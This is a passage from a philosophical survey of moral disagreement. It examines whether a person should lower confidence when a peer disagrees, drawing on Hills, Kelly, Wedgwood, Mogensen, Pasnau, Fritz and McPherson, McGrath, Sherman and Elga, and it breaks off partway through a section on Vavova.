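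Fritz observes that Hills argues against suspending judgement in response to disagreement but takes no clear position on merely reducing confidence. If your credence that eating meat is permissible were 0.9, Hills would object to your lowering it to 0.5 just because your friend disagrees, but it is unclear whether she would object to 0.75. Taken literally, the fourth premise rules out both reductions, since even a small one gives some weight to your friend's opinion. But Hills accepts that enough disagreement can defeat your knowledge, and it would be odd to accept that you no longer know something yet stay exactly as sure of it.

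McHugh, reviewing the book, stresses that Hills allows other people's views to lead you to re-evaluate your own, while still relying on your own judgement. If your friend disagrees with you, you may go back over the arguments and change your mind if you find a mistake. But Hills thinks that if you find no mistake, you shouldn't count your friend's conclusion against your own.

### The egoist who must suspend judgement

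Hills developed this argument to deal with the egoist, a much more radical dissenter than a vegetarian friend. An egoist thinks that each person's reasons for acting concern only that person. She can accept that eating pork causes suffering and still deny that this gives her any reason to stop.

Hills distinguishes two ways of answering the egoist, as Cummiskey (2012) explains in his review of *The Beloved Self*. An ambitious vindication of morality would be a valid argument against egoism from premises that an egoist would accept. A modest vindication uses premises that people who already believe in morality accept, and aims only to show them that their belief is reasonable.

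Hills thinks that the ambitious attempts fail, partly because egoism comes in several forms. The standard egoist says you have reason only to maximise your own happiness. The Kantian egoist says you should always treat the humanity in your own person, but not in anyone else, as an end. The virtue egoist recommends the character traits that best promote your own flourishing. For example, an argument against pursuing happiness above all does not count against Kantian egoism.

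Disagreement is a problem even for a modest vindication of morality. If an egoist has the same evidence as you and reasons just as well, she is your peer, and it seems you should both suspend judgement about whether there are any moral reasons. McHugh notes that Hills finds little consolation in the fact that the egoist would have to suspend judgement too.

Hills argues that the two sides have different aims. A good moral agent wants to act for the right reasons, so she aims at understanding and may rely on her own judgement. The egoist cares about how her life goes, and for that she needs only true beliefs about what will benefit her. She has no special reason to prefer understanding to knowledge, so she must follow the usual rule and suspend judgement when a peer disagrees. As Cummiskey sets out the argument, only the believer in morality can therefore keep her view when the two of them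 disagree. If the argument works, it shows that it is irrational to go on believing egoism, though not that egoism is false.

### Cummiskey's objections

Cummiskey admires the book but doubts that someone who believes in morality can claim to understand morality. Hills says that moral understanding requires a grasp of the basis of morality, yet she spends two-thirds of the book arguing that nobody has established morality's authority against the egoist. Cummiskey thinks a moral agent who cared about understanding would therefore have to admit that she lacks it.

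One could reply that an explanation needn't justify everything it relies on. You might understand why it is wrong to torment a pig without being able to show an egoist why she should care. This seems right about ordinary moral questions, but it helps less against the egoist, because she disputes the authority of moral reasons.

Cummiskey also points out that the egoist gives arguments and doesn't just state her disagreement. Hills agrees that a good moral agent must take arguments into account, so a rule about opinions offered without argument doesn't entitle anyone to dismiss the egoist.

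Another objection is that some egoists may also care about understanding. If a Kantian has reason to want to be rightly oriented towards reasons, a Kantian egoist seems to have the same reason, and a virtue egoist might count practical wisdom as part of her own flourishing. Cummiskey says Hills addresses this only briefly. If the objection succeeds, these egoists may also rely on their own judgement, and the asymmetry disappears.

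These three objections do little to help your vegetarian friend. You and she both think there are moral reasons and disagree about what they imply, so you don't need to answer the egoist before you can claim to understand anything about meat. But Cummiskey has two more objections that apply to moral disagreement in general. He argues that Hills relies on a distinctively Kantian view of what matters in morality. Consequentialists think that doing as much good as possible is what fundamentally matters, and that being rightly oriented towards reasons isn't important for its own sake. If your friend's dissent would lead you to stop causing suffering, a consequentialist will find it hard to see why you should ignore it to make up your own mind.

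He also points to religious traditions in which people defer to authority. Islamic ethics emphasises submission to God's will, in part by deferring to the testimony of religious scholars, and many Christians, Jews and Buddhists defer to their teachers. Hills acknowledges these traditions but says they miss something of moral significance. Her position is consistent, but it means her argument will persuade only people who already put a high value on judging for themselves.

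### Uliefs

Hills's view seems to require you to ignore good evidence, which is usually irrational. In her 2015 chapter, she tries to remove this difficulty by asking what sort of mental state a moral judgement is.

Hills finds three claims plausible: moral judgements are beliefs, beliefs should respond to evidence (including reliable testimony), and moral judgements should not respond to pure moral testimony. They can't all be true if "belief" means the same thing in each, and she suggests that it doesn't. Philosophers already use "desire" both for a particular state and for a family of attitudes that includes loyalties and projects, and she thinks "belief" is similarly ambiguous. In the broad sense, a belief is any state that represents the world as a certain way and that people typically form in response to evidence. In the narrow sense, it is a state of this kind that aims at knowledge.

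She then introduces another kind of broad belief, a "ulief", which aims at exercised moral understanding. You have exercised moral understanding when you have the six abilities and use them in making your judgement. A ulief has this aim in the sense that you should form it in a way that, if things go well, leads to exercised understanding. You don't have to think of yourself as pursuing this aim.

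Your judgement that a sales tax is unjust is a narrow belief if it is sensitive to somebody's bare statement that the tax is unjust, and a ulief if it is sensitive to arguments, counterexamples and thought experiments but not to such statements. Uliefs are otherwise much like ordinary beliefs. They can be true or false, and you can reason from them. You might ulieve that taxes which fall more heavily on the worse off are unjust, narrowly believe that a sales tax falls more heavily on them, and conclude that it is unjust. If you ulieve that eating meat is permissible and your friend ulieves that it is wrong, you disagree and can't both be right.

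Hills uses this to argue that ignoring a reliable friend can be epistemically rational. Ignoring her would presumably be irrational if you were aiming at knowledge, since you could get that by trusting her. But a ulief aims at moral understanding and should be judged by standards that reflect that aim, and you can exercise your moral understanding only by making up your own mind. So you can have an epistemic reason not to defer, as well as a moral one.

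Hills admits that nobody has talked about uliefs before, but replies that people have no special authority about how their minds work, so they could easily have failed to notice the distinction. She also denies that she is multiplying mental states without need, on the grounds that knowledge and understanding really are different and that it matters morally which of them people aim at.

Hills finds it harder to say how uliefs and narrow beliefs are related. Suppose you grew up believing, on your family's word, that abortion is always wrong, and then you think it through and reach the same conclusion. She suspects that the ulief typically replaces the old belief, because you have to treat the question as open before you can answer it for yourself. But she thinks you can have both at once, and that they can even conflict.

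Her example is Stanley Milgram's experiment, in which an experimenter told people to give a screaming victim what they took to be increasingly severe electric shocks, and 65% went all the way to 450 volts. On one interpretation, which Hills takes from Sabini and Silver, the participants treated the experimenter as an authority on what was right in his laboratory. She suggests that so many hesitated and protested but carried on because they narrowly believed on his authority that it was acceptable to continue, while the screams led them to ulieve that it was wrong. She accepts that the experiment's interpretation is highly controversial and that one could describe the participants as simply having conflicting beliefs. So the experiment illustrates uliefs but gives little independent reason to think they exist. It is also about obeying an authority, which is quite different from losing some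 confidence because an equal disagrees.

Hills suspects that people can form uliefs about any subject on which they can form narrow beliefs. This makes it harder to exempt morality in particular. A diner who got $43 could say that he was trying to understand the arithmetic, so he didn't need to consider his friend's answer of $45. Presumably Hills would say that it isn't important for him to divide the bill himself, so he should aim at the right number. But then her argument again depends mostly on the moral importance of understanding, and someone who cares more about getting moral questions right will not find uliefs much of a reason to keep their view.

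### When you should listen, and when you should defer

Hills does allow you to take advice, as well as heed facts and arguments, as long as you assess the advice critically. She also accepts that children have to take some moral claims on trust, because they need something to start from.

Some adults should defer too. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but tends to notice only the most blatant cases. When women he knows call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it. Hills agrees that someone with good reason to think his own judgement is too biased or flawed may do better to trust others. She compares such a person to an intemperate person deciding whether to have a single glass of wine, as a temperate person would. Some intemperate people can stop at one glass and will become more temperate by trying,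 but others will fail and shouldn't attempt it.

Even a virtuous person may defer when she has reason to think her judgement is impaired. Hills also warns that it could be disastrous for people with very bad judgement to try to judge as a virtuous person does.

These concessions are sensible, but they make it difficult to rule out disagreement as a reason to revise a moral belief. You need to know whether you are more like the virtuous person or more like Peter, and you can't always tell by examining your own reasoning, since you may think you understand when you don't. One of the main ways Peter could discover his problem is by noticing how often women he has reason to trust disagree with him. If disagreement can give him good reason to defer, it is hard to see why it should never make anyone else less confident.

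### Can you be wrong without being at fault?

Hills advises people to rely on their own best judgement whether their views are true or false. Suppose you think conscientiously about meat, reject your friend's opinion because you can find nothing wrong with your reasoning, and turn out to be mistaken. You haven't achieved moral understanding, because understanding requires truth, but you seem to have done what a good moral agent should do. So Hills's position appears to allow that someone who follows her conscience can be wrong without being at fault.

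This has some appeal. People sometimes reach false conclusions from misleading evidence, and it would be harsh to blame them for every mistake. You might also think better of someone who tried hard to work out what was right and failed than of someone who got it right by doing as she was told.

But your friend's disagreement was also evidence you had. Christensen's drugged doctor is at fault if she has nobody check the dose, however carefully she worked it out. Someone who ignores a reliable friend's moral disagreement seems rather similar, especially if others will suffer if she is wrong. Hills could answer that doctors need to get the dose right, while moral agents also need to act for the right reasons. That explains why a moral agent should do her own thinking, but not why she is blameless if she ignores a sign that her thinking has gone wrong.

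## The epistemic case for standing firm

Hills's argument gives you a reason to stand firm only if you value moral understanding. But several philosophers think that even if you just want your view about meat to be true, you may keep much, and perhaps all, of your confidence when your friend disagrees.

### Kelly's total evidence view

Kelly, who objected that equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant, proposes what he calls the total evidence view. On this view, what you should believe after a disagreement depends on all the evidence you then have, including both the original arguments and what each of you concluded from them.

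Suppose the familiar arguments strongly support the view that eating meat is permissible. You see this and have a credence of 0.8, while your friend misjudges the arguments and has a credence of 0.2. Once you tell each other your verdicts, you both have the arguments and the two verdicts as evidence. Since you are peers, the verdicts are about equally strong evidence on opposite sides. The arguments still favour your view, so Kelly thinks you should both end up somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8. You would lower your credence a little, while your friend would have to change sides. If she had judged the arguments correctly and you had not, you would have to change sides instead.

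Kelly supports this by asking why anyone's opinion counts as evidence. If it rains 80% of the time when a forecaster predicts rain, her prediction is evidence of rain. Litmus paper turning red is evidence of acid for the same reason, since it reliably indicates acid. Because opinions and other facts become evidence in the same way, he sees no reason to count only the opinions and ignore the other facts.

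Defenders of equal weight can reply that their view is itself a way of following your total evidence, as Stewart Cohen argues in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*. Cohen also argues that even someone who judged the original evidence correctly should give a peer's view the same weight as her own. One reason to think so is that your verdict already reflects the arguments, so if you count both, you may be counting the arguments twice.

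Kelly doesn't think that judging correctly allows you to ignore your friend. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof of a disputed conjecture and shows it to her colleagues one at a time. Each examines it independently and declares it unsound. After that, she can't reasonably remain practically certain that the proof is sound. And if all their verdicts together should make her less confident, the first should already have done so a little. Otherwise she could dismiss each later verdict in the same way and never lose any confidence. To give a colleague's verdict no weight, she would have to be certain that he was the one who was mistaken, and she isn't entitled to be certain of that even though it is true.

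It is less clear why a single dissenter should bring you below 0.8, since two equally strong pieces of evidence on opposite sides would normally cancel out. Kelly says that they should still move you towards the middle, because more of your total evidence now supports having no opinion, but he gives no formula for how far you should move.

The relative weight of arguments and opinions varies from case to case. If one of the diners at Christensen's restaurant announced that each person owed $450, more than the whole bill, the others could more or less dismiss her answer, however good her record, because the other evidence would overwhelm her opinion. But as more peers reach their verdicts independently, their opinions count for more relative to the arguments, until the opinions in effect settle the matter. Kelly stresses that large numbers mean little unless people reached their opinions independently.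 He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Kelly thinks Cohen should sharply discount opinions that people picked up from their teachers.

Kelly also answers Elga's horse race argument. Elga's absurd result depends on a policy of being 70% confident that you are right whenever you and your friend disagree, and Kelly rejects any such policy. In his view, the evidence in some disagreements will make it more likely that you are wrong. But if your opinions were better supported in most of a long series of disagreements, and you could see that they were, he thinks you could reasonably conclude that you were the better judge.

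### What if you can't tell who reasoned well?

The obvious objection is that Kelly's advice doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether she or the other person judged the evidence correctly. You and your friend could both read his article, each conclude that your own judgment of the arguments about meat was correct, and both keep your original views.

Kelly accepts that you often can't tell whose reasoning is better. He describes a seminar in which a classmate at first seems as sensible as you. Over the semester you disagree more and more, his replies to objections strike you as weak, and you come to think less of his judgement. His replies may really be weak, or you may be too attached to your own views to see the merits of his. The two cases might feel the same to you, but Kelly says it still matters which is true. Bad reasoning can feel just as convincing as good reasoning, and we don't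 conclude from this that it justifies beliefs equally well.

This seems right as an account of whose belief is reasonable. Equal weight also relies on facts you can get wrong, such as who your peers are. But Kelly's answer works less well as advice. Suppose you try to follow his view by keeping a credence of 0.7 whenever you go back over the arguments and still think you judged them correctly. If you nearly always think so, you will be 70% confident through a long series of disagreements in which your peer is right as often as you are. Kelly could rightly say that you weren't following his view in the half you got wrong, but you had no way of knowing which half that was. His view gives you a good reason to look at the arguments again instead of counting opinions, but you still can't be sure that you are the one who may stay more confident.

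### Trusting your own intuitions

In Kelly's examples, both people have the same evidence, but in some moral disagreements they don't. You and your friend might both consider a case where a farmer painlessly kills a pig that has lived well, and this might seem fine to you and wrong to her. Philosophers call such a reaction an intuition, meaning a verdict that seems true to you but isn't the conclusion of an explicit argument.

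Wedgwood (2010), in *The moral evil demons*, argues that when a friend disagrees with you, you may treat your own intuitions differently from hers. You can base a belief directly on your own intuition, but not on hers, because you don't have it. You know only that she has it, and you need some further reason to treat that as a guide to the truth. Wedgwood thinks that what it is rational for you to believe depends on your own mental states. You can therefore rationally have a basic trust in your present intuitions, without first checking that they are reliable, and no such trust in hers. He allows that disagreement may give you reason to be less confident, but denies that you must always suspend judgement.

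Mogensen, in *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, objects that Wedgwood's view gives the wrong result when you disagree with yourself. He imagines reading about a trolley that is about to kill five people. It can be diverted onto a loop, where it will hit one person whose body will stop it. Diverting it strikes him as permissible. After a cigarette break, he rereads the description just as carefully, and now diverting the trolley strikes him as wrong. On Wedgwood's view, only the second intuition can guide him directly, so he could go with that one unless he had separate evidence that the first was reliable. Mogensen thinks he plainly should suspend judgement.

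Your own earlier intuition may count against your present one, and Mogensen argues that your friend's should too. He argues that you should suspend judgement when your disagreement comes down to a clash of intuitions and you have no independent reason to think she is more likely to be mistaken. He supports this with Derek Parfit's example in which surgeons divide a man's brain between two bodies, and two people wake up with his memories and character. Parfit used it to argue that identity isn't what matters in survival, and Mogensen uses similar cases to argue that an intuition doesn't deserve special trust just because it is yours.

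Wedgwood has an example on the other side. If he learned that he would one day find it admirably tough-minded of the police to torture suspects, he would conclude that his moral sense was going to get worse, and he wouldn't start to doubt his present opposition to torture. Mogensen agrees with the conclusion but explains it differently. Wedgwood knows a good deal about his present state of mind and can rule out some obvious sources of bias, but he has no idea what will happen to him before he comes to approve of torture. He therefore has independent grounds for trusting his present self. This explanation is plausible but seems incomplete, because many people would probably be surer that torture is wrong than that their present judgement is free of bias.

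### Does this also license the bigot?

It might simply seem obvious to a man that sex between men is wrong. The intuition is his own, he has it now, and it can guide his beliefs as directly as your intuitions guide yours. If you may trust your intuitions without checking them first, he may do the same with his.

Wedgwood could point out that a belief can be rational and still be false. The basic trust is also only a starting point. The bigot may have other intuitions that conflict with this one, such as that it is wrong to condemn people for something that harms nobody. He would then have to give something up. He might also find evidence that his belief came from one of the "moral evil demons" of Wedgwood's title, which are influences such as culture or upbringing that could lead people into moral error without their noticing. That evidence would give him a reason to doubt his view.

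But some bigots have coherent intuitions, and Wedgwood's view seems to imply that they can rationally keep their beliefs. Kelly's view is less permissive, because misjudging the reasons doesn't count in a bigot's favour. Mogensen's view can require the bigot to suspend judgement, but it requires the same of his opponents unless they have independent grounds for thinking him mistaken. A rule that makes people suspend judgement when only their intuitions conflict can't apply just to those with bad intuitions. It therefore seems better to accept that a bigot could be rational and wrong. But this makes Wedgwood's permission to keep your belief much less reassuring, because you would have it even if your own intuitions were terrible.

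### Different starting points

In *Cognitivism and Moral / Philosophical Peer Intransigence* (2018), Chappell defends standing firm by appealing to assumptions instead of intuitions. He says that a peer's disagreement counts against your view only if it is evidence that you have made a mistake by your own standards. The diners who get $43 and $45 accept the same arithmetic, so at least one of them must have made a mistake. But if your friend starts from the assumption that a pig's pain matters as much as a person's, and you assume it matters much less, you could reach opposite conclusions about meat without either of you making a mistake. Her conclusion shows that her starting point is different, but Chappell denies that this difference is any evidence against yours.

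Chappell was replying to Cosker-Rowland's argument that moral judgements aren't beliefs. Cosker-Rowland argues that beliefs respond to what people take to be evidence, and that people take a peer's disagreement to be evidence. But we can make sense of someone whose moral judgement doesn't respond to a peer's disagreement at all, so Cosker-Rowland concludes that this judgement isn't a belief. Chappell points out that the same reasoning would imply that philosophical judgements in general aren't beliefs, which he finds absurd. He rejects the claim that a peer's disagreement is always evidence. A reader commented that he could understand someone keeping a belief while regarding a peer's disagreement as evidence against it, but found it hard to understand how her confidence wouldn't drop even slightly.

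Chappell is right that a disagreement doesn't always undermine your reasoning. But you often can't tell whether your friend has a different starting point or has noticed that you applied your own inconsistently. For example, you might assume that animal pain matters little and still be horrified when somebody kicks a dog. Starting points can also be wrong. Chappell says it is incoherent to regard different basic assumptions as just as likely to be correct as your own, but you can hold an assumption without being certain of it. If you have a credence of 0.7 that a pig's pain matters much less than a person's, it is reasonable to ask whether you should lower it because sensible people disagree. If you say you never should, because you and they have different starting points, a bigot could defend his view in the same way.

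### When the decision is yours

Gowans (2010), in *Moral Virtue and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, defends steadfastness for a narrower class of cases, in which morally virtuous peers disagree about what to do. He compares them to a baseball manager deciding whether to change pitchers during a game. He argues that the manager's role and responsibility, and the complexity of the decision, favour sticking with his own judgement, and that the same can be true of moral decisions.

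Suppose your uncle is dying and you have to decide whether to tell him that his son has been arrested. Your sister, who is as kind and sensible as you are, would keep it from him. You are the one at his bedside, you will have to answer for your decision, and you are weighing many small things that might be hard to put into words. It seems reasonable to do what you think best even if you can't persuade her.

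But this supports acting on your own judgement better than it supports staying equally sure of it. The manager can leave the pitcher in while thinking that his coach is as likely to be right as he is, because somebody has to decide and it is his job. Complexity also creates more chances to make mistakes, which is a reason for everyone to be less confident. And Gowans's argument is hard to apply to the general question of whether eating meat is permissible, since nobody has the job of deciding that.

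### The value of trusting yourself

Pasnau makes a larger concession to conciliationists than any of these philosophers. He assumes that, at least in some cases, you should give the other person's view equal weight if all you want is to have true beliefs and avoid false ones. But he thinks self-trust is also valuable, and that its value doesn't come from making you more likely to be right.

Pasnau's example is a political disagreement. Mike thinks taxing the wealthy to help the poor violates people's rights, and Elinor thinks it is among the most important things a government does. Each knows the other's arguments and regards the other as equally intelligent and well informed. If Elinor found Mike's arguments somewhat persuasive, she could suspend judgement and still be trusting herself. But suppose they don't persuade her at all. To give Mike's view equal weight, she would have to take seriously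 a position she sees no merit in, just because he holds it. Pasnau thinks there is something bad about separating your beliefs in this way from how things seem to you.

This resembles Hills's concern with understanding, but Pasnau draws a weaker conclusion. He thinks Elinor could either stand firm or suspend judgement without doing anything wrong.

Pasnau doesn't think self-trust always matters. Two skiers who have taken the same avalanche course dig a trench and find hard layers of snow between softer ones. One remembers learning that this is dangerous, and the other remembers learning that it means the snow is stable. They should suspend judgement and probably turn back. Pasnau doesn't think the danger is the reason they should suspend judgement, because it would be just as silly to insist on your own memory of a cupcake recipe. He thinks self-trust matters more on questions you have thought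 about for a long time or that are central to who you are.

Unfortunately, these are also questions on which people, like the violinist's parent, have strong motives to believe what suits them.

Pasnau's position also sounds inconsistent. If Elinor accepts that equal weight is epistemically rational, she seems to think her view has only an even chance of being true, yet she still believes it. Pasnau replies that Elinor thinks her view is very likely true, while recognising that she would give it an even chance if she cared only about following the evidence. That removes the contradiction, but it means she is knowingly more confident than her evidence supports. Even if she is entitled to be, Pasnau hasn't given her an epistemic reason to think she is right.

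### Does it depend on what moral judgements are?

Fritz and McPherson begin *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics* with a case in which standing firm seems obviously right. You judge that homosexuality is morally permissible. You know that an enormous number of people, past and present, have judged otherwise, and that many of them don't disagree with you about any non-moral fact. It seems you can stay about as confident as you were. By contrast, if you work out a tip in your head and many of your friends get a different figure, you should become less confident, as in Christensen's restaurant case.

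Being surer about homosexuality doesn't explain the difference, since you ought to lose confidence in your answer about the tip even if you were extremely sure of it. The importance of the question doesn't explain it either, since your friends' answer would still be a reason to doubt yours if the same sum gave the code to disarm a bomb. Fritz and McPherson therefore consider the general claim that it is often rational to be more steadfast about purely moral disagreements than about otherwise similar non-moral ones. They grant this claim without defending it so they can ask what might explain it.

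Some philosophers think the best explanation is that there are no objective moral facts. Your friends' answer suggests you may be wrong about an objective fact of arithmetic. If ethics has no such facts, moral disagreement can't suggest that you are wrong about them. Fritz and McPherson test this idea on two families of theories.

On the first view, moral judgements don't describe the world. In the crudest version, judging that something is wrong is just having a negative feeling about it. Few if any rules of evidence apply to feelings, so other people's feelings give you no reason to change yours. But then it would also be fine to become much more confident because most people disagreed with you, and it is unclear why it would be irrational to judge both that kissing is wrong and that it isn't.

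A better version has to explain the thought that you could be mistaken. Fritz and McPherson imagine a utilitarian called Ulf. When he says that he might be wrong, he could mean that he might give up utilitarianism if he were better informed, more imaginative and more consistent. But it is also reasonable to think that someone with all these qualities could still be wrong. Once a theory can explain that thought, its defenders can no longer call disagreement irrelevant, because it could be evidence that you are the one who is wrong.

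On the second kind of theory, the meaning of a moral claim depends on context. In the simplest version, "homosexuality is permissible" just reports the speaker's attitudes. Other people's attitudes are no reason to change your mind about what yours are, so you can stand firm. But in this version you and your opponents aren't really disagreeing, because you are each describing your own attitudes.

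Fritz and McPherson consider two ways to repair it. James Dreier suggests that context selects a moral system, possibly the one most common in the speakers' society. You and your opponent can then be talking about the same thing, but she may be more accurate about it. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell suggest that we sometimes argue about how to use a word. Two people who know Jane's exact height can still argue about whether she is "tall", and people might argue about "wrong" in the same way. But if nearly every moral thinker you respect thought your standard for "wrong" was seriously flawed, you would have some reason to doubt that you should use it.

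In each case, the simple theories explain steadfastness but are implausible as accounts of moral judgement, and the more plausible ones don't easily explain it. Fritz and McPherson don't claim to have refuted every explanation of this kind. They set aside the view that all moral claims are false, because it doesn't seem to offer any explanation that believers in objective moral facts couldn't also use.

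Fritz and McPherson suggest a moral explanation instead. If you became agnostic about homosexuality because so many people condemn it, and let this affect your friendships and your politics, that would be morally awful. Letting prevailing opinion sway your moral commitments often seems to be a vice. If morality and rationality don't conflict here, standing firm must be rational too. They offer this explanation tentatively and leave open how the moral and the epistemic might be connected. But people who believe in objective moral facts can accept it as easily as people who don't, so the case gives neither side an advantage.

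Their example is persuasive partly because most of their readers already agree that homosexuality is permissible. Becoming unsure about eating meat because your friend thinks it is wrong is much less obviously awful. And if a man who condemns homosexuality became less sure after learning how many people reject his view, most of those readers would presumably think this an improvement. So whether giving way is a vice seems to depend partly on whether your view was right to begin with, which is what you and your friend disagree about.

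## Who counts as an equal on a moral question

The arguments so far, for and against revising, assume that your vegetarian friend is your peer. If you had good reason to think her a much worse judge of moral questions than you are, conciliationists would let you keep most of your confidence, and you wouldn't need Hills's or Kelly's arguments to justify keeping it. How much conciliationists would have you revise therefore depends on how many of the people who disagree with you are your peers. Some philosophers think you have to treat nearly everyone as a peer on moral questions, while others think your serious moral opponents are rarely your peers.

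### McGrath's argument

In a 2008 chapter, Sarah McGrath argued that we lack knowledge on the moral questions people dispute most. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, explains that she relies on an idea from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. A belief of yours is controversial in Sidgwick's sense if it directly conflicts with someone else's judgement and you have no more reason to suspect a mistake in their mind than in your own. Her argument is then:

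1. Our beliefs about hotly disputed moral questions, such as whether abortion is permissible, are controversial in Sidgwick's sense.
2. A belief that is controversial in Sidgwick's sense is not knowledge.
3. So our beliefs about hotly disputed moral questions are not knowledge.

Disagreement alone doesn't establish the first premise. Many people reject evolution, but almost all the relevant experts accept it, which gives you a reason to suspect that the dissenters are wrong. McGrath thinks you can't defend your view about abortion this way, because nobody can say who the moral experts are.

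Sherman finds the first premise more worrying than the conclusion. On some accounts of knowledge, a belief can fall slightly short of knowledge and still be well justified. But if your opponents are as likely to be right as you are, and you must give their views as much weight as your own, it is hard to see how your belief could be justified at all.

Sherman imagines giving equal weight to everyone who answered a 2014 Gallup poll of Americans, to show how much this would change. You would have to more or less suspend judgement about abortion and doctor-assisted suicide, and be highly confident that human cloning is wrong, since a large majority said so. Sherman tentatively thinks there is nothing inherently wrong with cloning, so he would have to change sides and become surer than he is now. There is also no reason to count only Americans. If everyone in the world counted equally, he suspects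 he would have to become unsure whether women should be treated as men's equals.

Moral reformers would have been in an even worse position. In *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist*, Sherman points out that almost everyone now holds some moral views that were once unpopular and sees their spread as progress. Somebody had to defend those views when nearly all her peers rejected them, and equal weight seems to imply that she should have given them up. A scientist can work on a theory without believing it. But people may only accept a new moral view once they have seen someone live by it, and a conscientious person will hesitate to live by a view she thinks is almost certainly wrong. This is a real drawback of equal weight, but it doesn't show that the reformers were reasonable to be so confident, since people with terrible new moral ideas have also ignored everyone around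 them.

### Why moral reliability is hard to check

McGrath thinks we can't identify moral experts, mainly because we have no independent check on who gets moral questions right. You can check a friend's sums against a calculator, and a forecaster's predictions against the weather. But if you marked your friend's answers to fifty moral questions, you would have only your own answers to mark them against, so her score would just measure how often she agrees with you.

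As Cosker-Rowland explains, this problem affects only the purely moral part of a question. If an economist predicts that a new tax will make the poor worse off, you can later check whether it did, but you can't check in the same way whether it would be wrong to make them worse off for the sake of some other benefit.

Qualifications don't obviously help identify who counts as an equal on a moral question. McGrath notes that moral philosophers have examined these questions thoroughly without converging on answers. She also thinks good moral training might consist in taking ethics courses, or just as well in growing up with virtuous people who spend little time on arguments. Cosker-Rowland is a little more optimistic about specialists. Suppose someone knows every argument about the ethics of human enhancement, has published her own, and has answered every objection to her critics' satisfaction.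 She might reasonably conclude that nobody who disagrees with her on this question is her peer. Cosker-Rowland admits that there may be few such people, or none.

McGrath's standard may also be too demanding. Jason Decker and Daniel Groll, whose objection Cosker-Rowland reports, apply it to the age of the Earth. Young-earth creationists disagree with biologists about the Earth's age and about who the experts are, since they trust their pastors. The fossil record doesn't settle who is right to everyone's satisfaction, because some pastors say God planted the fossils as misleading evidence. If knowledge required a check that both sides accept, biologists wouldn't know that the Earth is millions of years old.

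This is a good objection to the idea that morality is uniquely vulnerable to disagreement, and Cosker-Rowland concludes that conciliationism doesn't affect moral beliefs radically differently from other beliefs. But it doesn't give you a way to tell whether you or your friend is the better judge of the ethics of eating meat. Biologists can point to the fossil record, even if some people reject it, and it is not clear what you could point to instead.

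### Checking how people reached their views

You can sometimes check how someone arrived at her moral answers even if you can't check the answers themselves. Nathan King argued in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* (2011) that McGrath had not adequately supported her key premise, and that it was probably false. According to Sherman, McGrath then conceded that the abolitionists had good reason to think themselves better placed than their opponents, because financial interests in the slave trade were distorting those opponents' moral judgement. The abolitionists couldn't check the moral answers independently, but they could know that money distorts people's judgement about other things. McGrath still doubted that in any current controversy one side so clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or bias.

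Sherman suggests two moral disputes in which one side is better placed to judge, over same-sex marriage and over equality between men and women. He supports both, and he tries to show that his opponents are worse placed without just assuming that they are wrong. He therefore claims an advantage only if most people who have thought about it agree that it is one, those who lack it would probably have to admit as much if they thought about it, and there is a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed. He has heard moving sermons about marriage equality at Unitarian churches, but he doesn't count that as an advantage, since his opponents would say the sermons had indoctrinated him.

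He thinks three advantages do pass. People willing to consider that they might be wrong are more likely than dogmatists to correct their mistakes. People who resist new moral ideas may be showing a bias towards the status quo, which, judging by history, is common. And people who know about errors such as confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports your view, are more likely to guard against them. He needs to show only that most people with these advantages support equality, not that most supporters of equality have them.

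Cosker-Rowland objects that many supporters of equality are dogmatic about it too, and that if challenging the status quo counted in a view's favour, egoists could claim the same advantage. There is also some evidence that knowing about implicit biases doesn't reduce them. These criticisms are fair, especially of the second advantage, but Sherman's general approach seems right because it lets you investigate, at least a little, who counts as a peer without first settling the moral question.

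Sherman's tests may give unwelcome results, however. If you enjoy meat and have always eaten it, as most people around you do, the tests seem to favour your vegetarian friend.

### Ann and Beth

Elga uses an example to explain why people seldom regard their moral opponents as peers. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions.

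The independence requirement makes Ann set aside her reasoning about abortion, but Elga thinks she can still judge Beth by what Beth believes about souls, infants and rights. Based on those beliefs, Ann expects that if they disagree about abortion, Beth will probably be wrong. Beth can reason the same way about Ann, so neither has to regard the other as a peer.

On the simple model used earlier, Beth's disagreement could even make Ann more confident. If Ann thinks she gets questions like this right 90% of the time and Beth only 30%, Ann's credence should rise from 0.9 to about 0.95. Elga accepts that this can happen when the other person has been wrong often enough about related issues.

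Elga also accepts that you will defer most to people who already think much as you do. He denies that this amounts to ignoring opposing views, because you should still listen to everybody's arguments, and because friends who differ from you only slightly on related questions should often change your view considerably. As a result, the equal weight view avoids what he calls the problem of spinelessness, which is having to suspend judgement on every controversial issue.

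Beth could object that Ann isn't entitled to rely on her views about souls and rights, since they disagree about those too. Perhaps Ann should treat all these issues as one dispute and set aside everything she thinks about them. Elga replies that she would then have no definite opinion about Beth's reliability. He uses Jennifer Lopez as a comparison. If you know her partly from meeting her and partly from the tabloids, you can say what you would think of her without the tabloids. But there is no answer to what you would think of her if you set aside the fact that the Earth exists, because too many of your other beliefs depend on it. Similarly, Elga thinks the issues around abortion make up so much of Ann's moral outlook that, without her views on them, she has no basis for judging Beth, so the equal weight view doesn't settle whether she should revise her belief.

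Sherman considers two readings of this reply and thinks both fail. Elga might mean that Ann can't tell how credible Beth is. But then Ann has no right to assume that Beth isn't credible at all, and it would be at least as plausible to presume that people are peers until there is evidence that they aren't. Or Elga might mean that Ann has to rely on some of her moral outlook to judge anybody. Even so, she should ask what misled Beth so badly but didn't mislead Ann. If she can't answer, she knows that people can be badly wrong about these questions, and she has no justification for thinking that she isn't.

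### Vavova on what we should be unsure about

Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, thinks that conciliationists can resist this last step. She distinguishes two rules:

- You must revise unless you have good independent reason to think you are more likely to be right than the other person.
- You must revise if you have good independent reason to think the other person is at least as likely to be right as you are.

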